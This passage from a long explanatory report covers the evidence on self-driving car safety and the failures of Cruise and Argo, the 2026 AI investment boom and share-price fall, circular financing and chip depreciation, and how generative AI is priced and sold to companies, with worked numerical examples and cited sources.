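RAND's 2016 report "Driving to Safety" calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

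Even this assumes that nobody dies during the test. The same method gives higher requirements if there are deaths:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is fair, but counting crashes makes the task harder, because it raises the first figure to about 300 million miles. Developers also keep changing the software, so miles driven on older versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

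Waymo had driven more than 300 million driverless miles by late October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). That does not settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths, because they have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo said in its figures to June 2026 that it still had too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Injuries are much more common, so a company can collect useful evidence about them sooner, but it has to start carrying passengers before it can prove that its cars cause fewer deaths.

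Expansion is also slow because Waymo's cars use only roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In a new city, Waymo first runs its cars with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but only for employees. In Dallas, it admitted riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and everyone else in August, but it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. California also requires permits, and its regulator approved a large expansion there only in August 2026. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months, starting in spring 2026.

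The cars still need human help. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can ask a remote worker for more information, although Waymo says the car continues to do the driving. In California this happened 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### The companies that gave up

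| Developer | Valuation by investors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | $7.25 billion (2019) | Uber transferred it to the start-up Aurora in 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora |
| Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen | Over $7 billion (2019) | The owners closed it in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion |
| Cruise, majority-owned by GM | About $30 billion (2021) | GM stopped funding its taxi service in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion |

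Uber's troubles grew after March 2018, when one of its test cars, with a safety driver at the wheel, killed a pedestrian in Arizona. When Argo closed, Ford said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off, and it preferred to spend on systems that assist drivers.

Delay alone can ruin an investment of this kind. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on development and will own a business worth $20 billion when its service is ready. Its investors require a 15% annual return. If development takes three years, the project is worth about $8.6 billion today. If it takes ten, the project is worth minus $5.1 billion, even though the technology works and the business is still worth $20 billion when the service is ready. The project breaks even at about six and a half years. Ford could therefore have been right to close Argo even if it expected driverless taxis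 to succeed eventually.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but could not avoid her. The taxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). It was trying to pull over and had not detected her underneath it, NBC Bay Area reported. Rare events like this are hard to prepare for.

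Cruise made the consequences much worse by the way it dealt with regulators. A review by a law firm that Cruise hired found that the company meant to show them a full video, but connection problems prevented this in some meetings, and its staff never mentioned that the car had dragged the woman (Fortune, 2024). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned about the dragging from another agency, according to a summary by Luu. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October (*Order of Suspension*, 2023), and the company soon stopped driverless service nationwide.

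Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete reports (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*) and admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. These penalties did far less damage than the loss of the permit. When GM ended the taxi service in December 2024, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, not the accident, but the accident had already delayed Cruise by more than a year.

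A single accident is very little evidence of whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. But Cruise did not publish its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate.

### Waymo and its rivals in late 2026

Waymo provided about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. That is roughly 357,000 a week, only 8% above the previous weekly peak in April, and rides for the whole quarter fell by 3% from the quarter before. In February 2026, when Waymo served six metropolitan areas, it said new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, but it had added only about nine by the end of October. It also plans to offer rides abroad, in cities including London, Tokyo, Munich and Singapore.

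Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat and started offering some rides without one in January 2026. In China, Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service was providing more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis.

Waymo publishes more safety data than its American competitors. By June 2026 its cars had been in three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance on similar streets. IIHS made an independent comparison with older data, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Its main measure includes crashes that only damaged property:

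| City | Injury crashes compared with human drivers (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| All cities studied | −82% | −68% |

The IIHS figure for Austin comes from a small sample. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction across all cities, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The agreement is reassuring, although both studies rely on Waymo's mileage data.

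Waymo raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars have no driver to injure and often no passenger, which could lower their injury rate. But crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate even in an empty Waymo.

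The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers excludes freeways, does not adjust for the time of day, and covers cities with little snow. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a careful, sober driver would have a better record than that average. Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than typical drivers on these streets.

### Cost per ride and profit

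Waymo's cost per ride is not public. Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes Waymo in a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reported that the division's revenue had grown by 8% in a year. Waymo's rides in California grew by 53% over the same period, so either its average fare fell sharply or other businesses in the division shrank.

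If Waymo provided at least as many rides a week as in February, the division lost less than $400 per ride. This figure is an upper limit because the division includes other businesses and much of the money probably pays for research and expansion into new cities. One additional ride could cost far less.

Data from California helps explain why rides are expensive. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars there drove 48% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41% in the second. The average passenger travelled 4.25 miles, but the cars drove 8.2 miles per ride, up from 6.7 the quarter before. At an assumed running cost of $1.50 a mile, the cost per ride would have risen from about $10 to $12.

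Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, moved cars to prepare new areas, or used them less efficiently while freeways were closed to them. Growing faster than demand would worry investors most, while the other two problems might be temporary. Waymo needs many customers close together to keep its vehicles busy, as the online grocer Webvan did. But Waymo could still raise money when Webvan no longer could. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October.

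### Mitchell's explanation

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed overconfident AI forecasts to four mistaken assumptions. The first is that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards reaching the moon. The second is that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. Experienced drivers get through a busy junction with little conscious thought, so people can underestimate how much perception and prediction it involves.

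Mitchell's third target is what Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics, names that imply a program has abilities it may not have. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a good example. In 2021 the company told California's vehicle regulator that the software could not drive autonomously, according to an article that Mitchell cites. Her fourth target is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain, since human thinking may depend on having a body and emotions.

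The second and third assumptions explain the failed forecasts well. But Mitchell also thought that machines working in the human world would need something like human common sense, and Waymo's recovery supports this less. Waymo reduced the need for common sense by mapping roads, limiting where its cars drive and letting them request human help. About a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, Mitchell also listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected. Her explanation accounts for excessive optimism but gives no way to tell when a technology that has disappointed people for years is about to work.

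Technical difficulty cannot explain why Waymo survived when Argo and Cruise did not, since all three faced the same technical problem. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, was willing to keep paying for longer, and Waymo avoided losing its permits. Incentives probably also influenced the forecasts. A company that promised driverless cars in three years could attract investors and engineers more easily than one that promised them in ten, whatever its managers believed about intelligence.

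## The generative AI investment boom and the 2026 share-price fall

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next four years, companies spent far more on AI than investors had put into self-driving cars. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites some estimates that put AI spending above $1 trillion for 2026 alone. Much of this is capital expenditure on data centres and their chips.

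Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has received a large part of the money. Its quarterly revenue rose from $5.9 billion in the last full quarter before ChatGPT came out to $68.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026, $81.6 billion in the quarter to April and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. The October figure was about twice that of a year earlier, and net profit for that quarter was $65.3 billion. Revenue over the latest four quarters was $362 billion.

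Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Another $47.5 billion came from smaller AI cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses, whose combined purchases had nearly tripled in a year. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon can pay for chips out of profits from other products, while smaller cloud companies often have to borrow.

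The companies that develop AI models earn much less than Nvidia. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives these figures for the two leading developers:

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |
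| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

Adjusted figures leave out some expenses. Anthropic's adjusted margin implies a profit of about $2.5 billion, so the adjustments must have removed about $3.1 billion of costs. Even on the adjusted measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Its margin improved from −150% in the previous quarter, but its total loss grew by $0.8 billion.

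### Annualised revenue

Annualised revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, although its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, which annualises to only $40 billion. The figures differ because sales grew during the quarter. If the $50 billion figure is based on September alone, OpenAI took in about $4.2 billion that month and $5.8 billion in July and August together.

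The table estimates OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2026 if sales stay at September's level until the end of the year:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $23 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $27 billion |
| Third | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Fourth (estimate) | $12.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Whole year | About $35 billion | |

OpenAI has also projected about $35 billion for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Anyone who mistook the $50 billion for a year's sales would overestimate them by more than 40%. But annualised revenue can also reveal a slowdown early. In this example, fourth-quarter revenue is 25% higher than third-quarter revenue even though sales have not grown since September.

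A short sales peak can badly distort annualised revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue from advertising in ChatGPT rose from $2 billion to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a busy online shopping day. For example, a company that sells $38 million of advertising in a normal week has annualised revenue of about $2 billion. If it sells $58 million in one holiday week, annualising that week gives $3 billion. If sales then return to normal, the holiday week adds only $20 million, or 1%, to the year's total.

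Companies also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The developer can report $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or just $80 of revenue. Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

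### The IMF's 14 circular deals

In circular financing, a supplier or partner funds a company that commits to spend money with it. These deals resemble the loans that Lucent and Nortel made to telecom carriers, except that AI suppliers often buy shares in their customers as well. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund review of 14 such deals since 2023. Companies made commitments worth $1.4 trillion in future revenue in return for roughly $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt.

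The funding covers about two thirds of the commitments. If the companies that made the commitments also took on all the debt, they would need another $450 billion to pay for what they had promised to buy and $650 billion to repay the loans. That $1.1 trillion, which excludes interest, wages and other costs, would have to come from customers or new investors.

Circular deals can still make sense. A cloud company may be unable to borrow for a data centre until a customer has promised to use it, and the customer may be unable to promise until it has raised money. But announced totals can include money that nobody has firmly committed. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and for OpenAI to use at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Two months later, Nvidia's finance chief said the companies had still not completed a definitive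 agreement (Fortune, 2025).

The greater danger is that several companies depend on the same sales forecast. In a hypothetical case, an AI developer agrees to rent computing power from a cloud company for $20 billion a year for five years. The cloud company borrows $60 billion at 8% interest to buy the chips, so it has to pay about $15 billion a year on the loan, plus $3 billion a year in running costs. The chipmaker owns $10 billion of the developer's shares. Then the developer's sales disappoint, and it can pay for only half the computing power.

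| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pays $20 billion a year | Pays $10 billion a year |
| Cloud company | Has $2 billion a year left after costs and repayments | Is $8 billion a year short |
| Lenders | Expect full repayment | May have to seize and sell used chips |
| Chipmaker | Expects more orders and owns $10 billion of shares | Gets fewer orders and owns shares worth less |

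The chipmaker loses money both as a supplier and as a shareholder. It then has less to invest in other developers, which may have to cut their own orders. If several cloud companies fail at once, lenders will be selling similar chips at the same time and will get less for them. Vamvakidis and Wu warn of this kind of chain, in which stress at a company that receives investment lowers revenue forecasts and the value of the debt.

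Some of the effects could reach banks. In the IMF's stress test, banks with 22% of global banking assets would have too little capital under the regulators' rules, compared with 18% a year earlier. However, the test used a generally adverse scenario, not specifically a collapse in AI investment.

### How long chips last

A data centre's building can last for decades, but its chips lose value quickly as faster ones come out. Owners must therefore earn back the cost of the chips much sooner. The equal yearly payment that repays an asset over *n* years is:

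**yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors require. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which $6 billion is for chips and $4 billion is for a building that lasts 20 years. Running it costs $0.5 billion a year, and *r* is 10%.

| Chips last | Payment for chips | Payment for building | Running costs | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
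| 3 years | $2.41 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.50 billion | $3.38 billion |
| 4 years | $1.89 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.50 billion | $2.86 billion |
| 6 years | $1.38 billion | $0.47 billion | $0.50 billion | $2.35 billion |

If companies spent $1 trillion on data centres like this one, they would need $235 billion of revenue a year to repay it if the chips last six years, and $338 billion, or 44% more, if they last three. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at a yearly rate.

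This comparison is only rough. Not all AI spending goes on data centres, and hyperscalers also use their chips to sell advertising and serve other cloud customers. On the other hand, the calculation covers only one year's spending, and the developers have to pay staff as well as rent computing power.

A chip's useful life ends when it stops earning more than it costs to run, which may be long before it breaks. If a newer chip does the same work with much less electricity, the rental price of the old one falls. While computing power is scarce, customers will still pay for old chips. If demand fell, owners would probably have to retire them earlier.

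Companies write off the cost of chips over the years they expect to use them, and several large cloud companies have chosen five or six years for their servers. Critics have questioned such choices. KitGuru's *Leo Says 84* describes a dispute over how quickly Nvidia's customers should write off their chips, and reports that Nvidia sent some financial analysts a memo in late 2025 to rebut criticism of its accounts.

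Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of chips every year, and each batch earns $300 million a year after running costs. The chips turn out to last only three years.

| Year | Earnings from chips | Reported profit, six-year write-off | Reported profit, three-year write-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | $133 million | −$33 million |
| 2 | $600 million | $267 million | −$67 million |
| 3 | $900 million | $400 million | −$100 million |

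With the six-year write-off, the company reports a total profit of $800 million. It has really lost $200 million, because it overstates the value of its chips by $1 billion. The faster it grows, the longer new purchases can hide the problem. This differs from WorldCom's fraud because a company can honestly choose a six-year life and turn out to be wrong.

### The fall in share prices

In August 2026, enthusiasm for AI was still driving share prices to record levels, according to *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026). Nvidia's shares began to fall in early October and kept falling after 17 November, when the company reported the record quarter described above and forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next one. By 20 November the shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, the longest losing streak since 2008, and had lost 40% in a month, according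 to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026).

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November in the largest IPO in history. The company sold shares at $83 and raised $93.5 billion, more than the $85.7 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The shares ended their first day at about $97, a gain of roughly 17%, compared with an average of 96% for internet IPOs at the height of the dot-com boom. The next day they were trading at $87.28. The Nasdaq fell by more than 4.5% that day, Tangermann reported.

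At $83 a share, the $93.5 billion is only about 8% of Anthropic's shares, whereas internet companies usually sold about a fifth of theirs. A fairly small number of buyers can therefore set the price, as happened with dot-com shares before their lock-ups ended. Index funds have to buy many of these shares whatever they cost. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that the funds could buy up to 30% of the shares, presumably of those on the market, by the end of the year.

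Investors had several reasons to sell. Reuters cited doubts about how soon AI spending would pay off, political obstacles to building data centres, and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. On 20 November news organisations also reported that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry has not established any wrongdoing. It was at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

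On 4 December Nvidia said it would file its quarterly report late because it had found weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting. It was also reviewing whether some shipments of its most advanced chips in Taiwan had complied with American rules, and whether this affected its accounts, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Weak controls make errors more likely, but Nvidia said it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

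The other bad news was about OpenAI, which had ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the evening of 3 December. That was the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target. Both consumers and companies had spent less than OpenAI expected, according to *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its newest model. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both figures.

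Shares in companies that depend on OpenAI or on AI spending fell sharply. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, was up 15% in Tokyo before the report but finished the day down 7%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12% near the end of trading in New York, and the chip companies Broadcom and AMD were each down about 8%. Shares in the cloud and database company Oracle fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

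These falls look like the chain in the example above, but Nvidia's late filing came on the same day, so it is impossible to tell how much the OpenAI news contributed. The Nasdaq Composite closed 2.4% lower at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Most companies outside technology did much better, and about an hour before the close, more shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen than fallen.

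### 2000 and 2026 compared

| | Around 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuations | eToys was worth about 250 times its yearly sales | Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the past year |
| Profits | Most online shops lost money, and Amazon lost $1.4 billion in 2000 | Nvidia made $65.3 billion in a quarter, while OpenAI had an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion |
| Funding | Venture capital, IPOs, bonds and supplier loans | Hyperscalers' profits, growing debt, circular deals and IPOs |
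| Use of capacity | Carriers were using about 2.7% of American fibre strands in 2002 | Chip sales are still growing, but companies rarely publish how busy their chips are |
| Asset life | Decades for fibre | Perhaps three to six years for chips |
| Interest rates | The Federal Reserve's main rate reached 6.5% in May 2000 | Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December |

The valuation comparison depends on which sales figure one uses. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, its yearly revenue would be about $68 billion. Its total value, including shares that employees and others may still receive, was about $1.6 trillion, or 24 times that revenue. This is still very high, but eToys was valued at ten times that multiple of its yearly sales and had far less of a business.

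Interest rates may be a greater problem than they were after the dot-com crash, when the Federal Reserve cut them sharply. In December 2026 inflation was high, and traders saw about a 95% chance that the Fed would raise rates at its meeting on the 8th and 9th. Economists at the European Central Bank argued in August that governments and central banks had less room to respond than they had after 2000, Randall reports. Higher rates would hurt cloud companies that need to refinance their debts. They would also lower the share prices of companies whose profits lie far in the future.

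### Is it a bubble?

The best argument that AI shares are in a bubble is that companies have built far ahead of sales, and their equipment will not last long enough for sales to catch up. In the data-centre example, even if chips last six years, the investment requires much more revenue than the two leading developers currently earn. OpenAI has stopped growing, at least for two months, and its losses still exceed its revenue. Circular deals also make some of the industry's sales depend on continued investor funding, as dot-com advertising did.

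Share prices leave little room for disappointment. To give investors a 10% yearly return without paying dividends, Anthropic, valued at $1.6 trillion, would have to be worth about $4.1 trillion in ten years. If investors then valued it at 25 times its yearly profit, it would need to earn about $166 billion a year.

| Profit as a share of revenue in ten years | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
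|---|---|---|
| 30% | $553 billion | 23% |
| 10% | $1.66 trillion | 38% |

A company whose revenue has just grown 47% in a quarter could plausibly achieve the first of these, and perhaps the second. But few companies have kept up such growth for ten years from such a large base. Competition could also make the lower profit margin more realistic, since customers can switch between models. OpenAI had already cut its prices aggressively to regain momentum.

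The best argument against a bubble is that customers already pay large and fast-growing amounts for AI. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, and it came close to breaking even, whereas the online shops of 1999 doubled their sales without getting much closer to a profit. Two flat months at OpenAI may reflect one disappointing model or customers moving to a competitor, rather than a limit to demand. The hyperscalers have also been paying for much of the construction from profitable businesses, so a disappointment would not bankrupt them.

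Nvidia's shares have also become much cheaper relative to its profits. Tangermann reports that the fall to 20 November wiped out almost a year and a half of gains, while Nvidia's quarterly profit more than doubled in a year. Investors were therefore paying less than half as much for each dollar of profit as they had about 18 months earlier. The lower price is reassuring only if the profits last. Nvidia's sales depend on other companies' capital expenditure, as Lucent's did, and Lucent's revenue fell by 57% in two years when telecom carriers stopped building.

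The ECB economists argue that a sharp fall is likely whether or not AI shares are in a bubble. Overconfident investors may have paid too much and may lose confidence. But even rational investors would require a higher return once the whole economy depended on AI, which would lower share prices, as in Pástor and Veronesi's model of the dot-com boom. The fall since October is therefore weak evidence that prices were irrationally high before it.

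Based on the evidence up to 4 December, the word "bubble" fits some parts of the industry much better than others. The most exposed companies are probably cloud providers that have borrowed heavily to buy chips and depend on a few customers. They have to repay their debts even if those customers cut back, and the chips, their main asset, lose value every year.

Model developers' prospects are less certain, but they can cut some of their spending. OpenAI still needs investors' money, and the $20 billion it is trying to raise would cover less than six months of losses at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic is in a much stronger position, though its shareholders could lose heavily even if the company becomes profitable.

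Nvidia has large profits to protect it, but its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The new total is more than three years' worth of supplies at the third quarter's cost of sales. If Nvidia keeps growing, it will use them sooner, but if orders collapse, it could face the same difficulty as WorldCom, which had signed long leases for capacity it turned out not to need.

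Hyperscalers can survive a large write-off because they have other income. During trading on 20 November, Amazon and Microsoft were down by less than 1% when Nvidia was down by about 6%. Companies that only rent AI services risk even less. If too many chips are available, rental prices should fall, as the price of network capacity did after the telecom crash. But a buyer who gets a bankrupt data centre cheaply will get less lasting value than the buyers of Global Crossing's cables did, because the chips will soon need replacing, even though the building and its power supply may last for decades.

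## How generative AI is sold to companies

AI developers can earn back what investors have spent only if many other companies buy their products. A sale to a large company usually starts with a demonstration, continues with a pilot and ends with a contract. The buyer learns something different at each stage, and even a signed contract is weak evidence of how well the product will work in routine use.

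### From demonstration to contract

A sales demonstration shows that a product can do a few tasks at least once, but the seller chooses those tasks and can rehearse them. If a product succeeds at half of the tasks it tries, a salesperson who rehearses ten will find about five that work and can then show the customer only those.

A pilot is much better evidence because the product has to handle the buyer's own work, but it is also a sales method. Sellers often offer pilots cheaply or free so that a department head can approve one without involving the purchasing department. By the end, the seller has connected the product to the buyer's data, some employees rely on it, and the manager who proposed the trial wants it to succeed. Signing a contract is then easier than starting again with a competitor.

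Pilots tend to make a product look better than it is. Volunteers are keener than the average employee, and the seller's staff are there to fix problems. A short trial can also miss rare mistakes. If a product makes a serious error in one task out of 100, there is a 61% chance that a pilot of 50 tasks will show none. A buyer who then runs 10,000 tasks a year should expect about 100 such errors a year. Digital Equipment had a similar problem in 1979, when it tested XCON on only 50 orders.

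A contract shows that the buyer's managers expect enough benefit to commit money, but not that employees use the product. With a fixed fee, the seller reports the same revenue whether or not they do. The contract should state whether the seller may replace the underlying model. After a replacement, the pilot's results no longer describe the product the buyer has, and the new model may be worse at one of the buyer's tasks even if it is better on average.

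### Why a good score may not carry over

Sellers also quote benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a product completes 95% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Buyer's work | 20% | 80% | 51% |

The buyer will see the product fail about half the time, even though the 84% score is accurate. Failures are more common on long tasks, since a product that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks without an error.

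Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate "across all types of text" from generative AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). In an April 2025 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, alleged that this accuracy did not carry over to general-purpose content, on which independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate. Guessing by coin toss would average 50%.

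The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adjusted the model to classify only academic writing, although it advertised the tool as also trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC announced that, under the final order, Workado may not make any claim about the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence "at the time it is made" and must email eligible customers about the settlement.

### Three ways of charging

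Sellers mostly charge per user, per token or per completed task. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the cost of running a model rises with the number of tokens it reads and writes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. The 900 light users each give the product 10 tasks a month, and the 100 heavy users each give it 210, which makes 30,000 tasks in total. Each task takes 100,000 tokens, and the product completes two out of three. Computing costs the seller $6 per million tokens, or $18,000 a month. The seller could bill the company $30,000 a month by charging $30 per user, $10 per million tokens, or $1.50 per completed task.

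The bills differ as soon as something changes:

| What happens | Seller's computing cost | Bill per user | Bill per token | Bill per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use is as expected | $18,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Light users stop using the product | $12,600 | $30,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Heavy users double their use | $30,600 | $30,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| Each task takes twice as many tokens | $36,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
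| The product completes half as many tasks | $18,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |

When a product is priced per user, the buyer risks paying for employees who ignore it, and the seller risks losing money on those who use it heavily. A light user costs the seller $6 a month and a heavy user $126, but each brings in $30. The seller therefore needs at least four light users for every heavy one to break even, and will usually set limits on use. A buyer that purchased licences only for its 100 heavy users would pay $3,000 a month for computing that cost the seller $12,600.

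When a vendor charges per token, the buyer takes nearly all the risk. It pays more if a new model writes longer answers, and it pays for failed attempts. Employees may not know what a request costs, so the monthly bill can be higher than the finance department expected.

With a price per completed task, the seller pays for failures and inefficiency. The buyer's bill still rises with use, but so does the amount of finished work. Agreeing on what counts as finished is difficult. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each question its AI agent resolves. It counts a question as resolved if the customer says so or leaves without asking for more help. If a fifth of the customers counted this way had given up, the price per question actually resolved would be about $1.24.

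### How sellers changed their prices

In January 2025 Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an add-on to its office software, which had cost businesses $20 or more per user per month. It included Gemini in the standard subscription and raised the price of one common plan from $12 to $14. This spread the cost over every user, including those who never open the assistant. Microsoft kept charging $30 per user for its full Copilot assistant. In December 2025 it announced that one of its main office subscriptions for large companies would go up from $36 to $39 in July 2026, citing new AI and security features.

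Salesforce tried several ways of charging for its AI agents in about a year. It launched them in late 2024 at $2 per conversation. In May 2025 it added a price of 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order, so a conversation with four actions costs 40 cents and one with 30 costs $3. Later that year it offered per-user licences, which make bills easier to predict.

The gap between light and heavy users is especially wide for programming tools. In June 2025 the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, changed its $20 monthly plan from 500 fast requests to $20 worth of model use at the model developers' prices. Some subscribers used this up quickly and received unexpected charges, which the company refunded with an apology.

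These changes suggest that a flat price works best for office assistants, which most employees use lightly, while sellers of agents and coding tools need to charge at least partly for usage. Prices may change, though. OpenAI cut its prices sharply in late 2026 to win back customers, and a buyer with a long contract at a fixed price per token would miss such cuts.

### Engineers inside the customer's company

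Some sellers send their engineers to work with a customer for weeks or months. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, made the practice well known and calls these employees forward-deployed engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic expanded similar teams in 2025. The engineers watch how the customer's employees do a task, connect the product to the customer's systems, and build tests from the customer's own cases.

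This deals with the integration work that delayed data-mining projects at online shops 25 years ago, but it is expensive. If two engineers cost $300,000 for six months, and the customer in the pricing example contributes $12,000 a month after computing costs, the seller would need just over two years to recover the expense. Sellers therefore reserve the service for very large customers or charge for it.

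Such a project shows a buyer only what the product can do with expert help. If nobody at the company can maintain the connections and tests after the engineers leave, the product may get worse, as many expert systems did when their developers moved on.

### AI-washing cases

AI washing means claiming to use AI when one doesn't, or exaggerating what the AI does. In the United States, the SEC pursues such claims when they mislead investors, and the FTC pursues them when they mislead customers. Most cases settle without an admission of wrongdoing, so courts have rarely tested the regulators' allegations.

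In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had told the public that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would do well. The SEC found that Delphia didn't have the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

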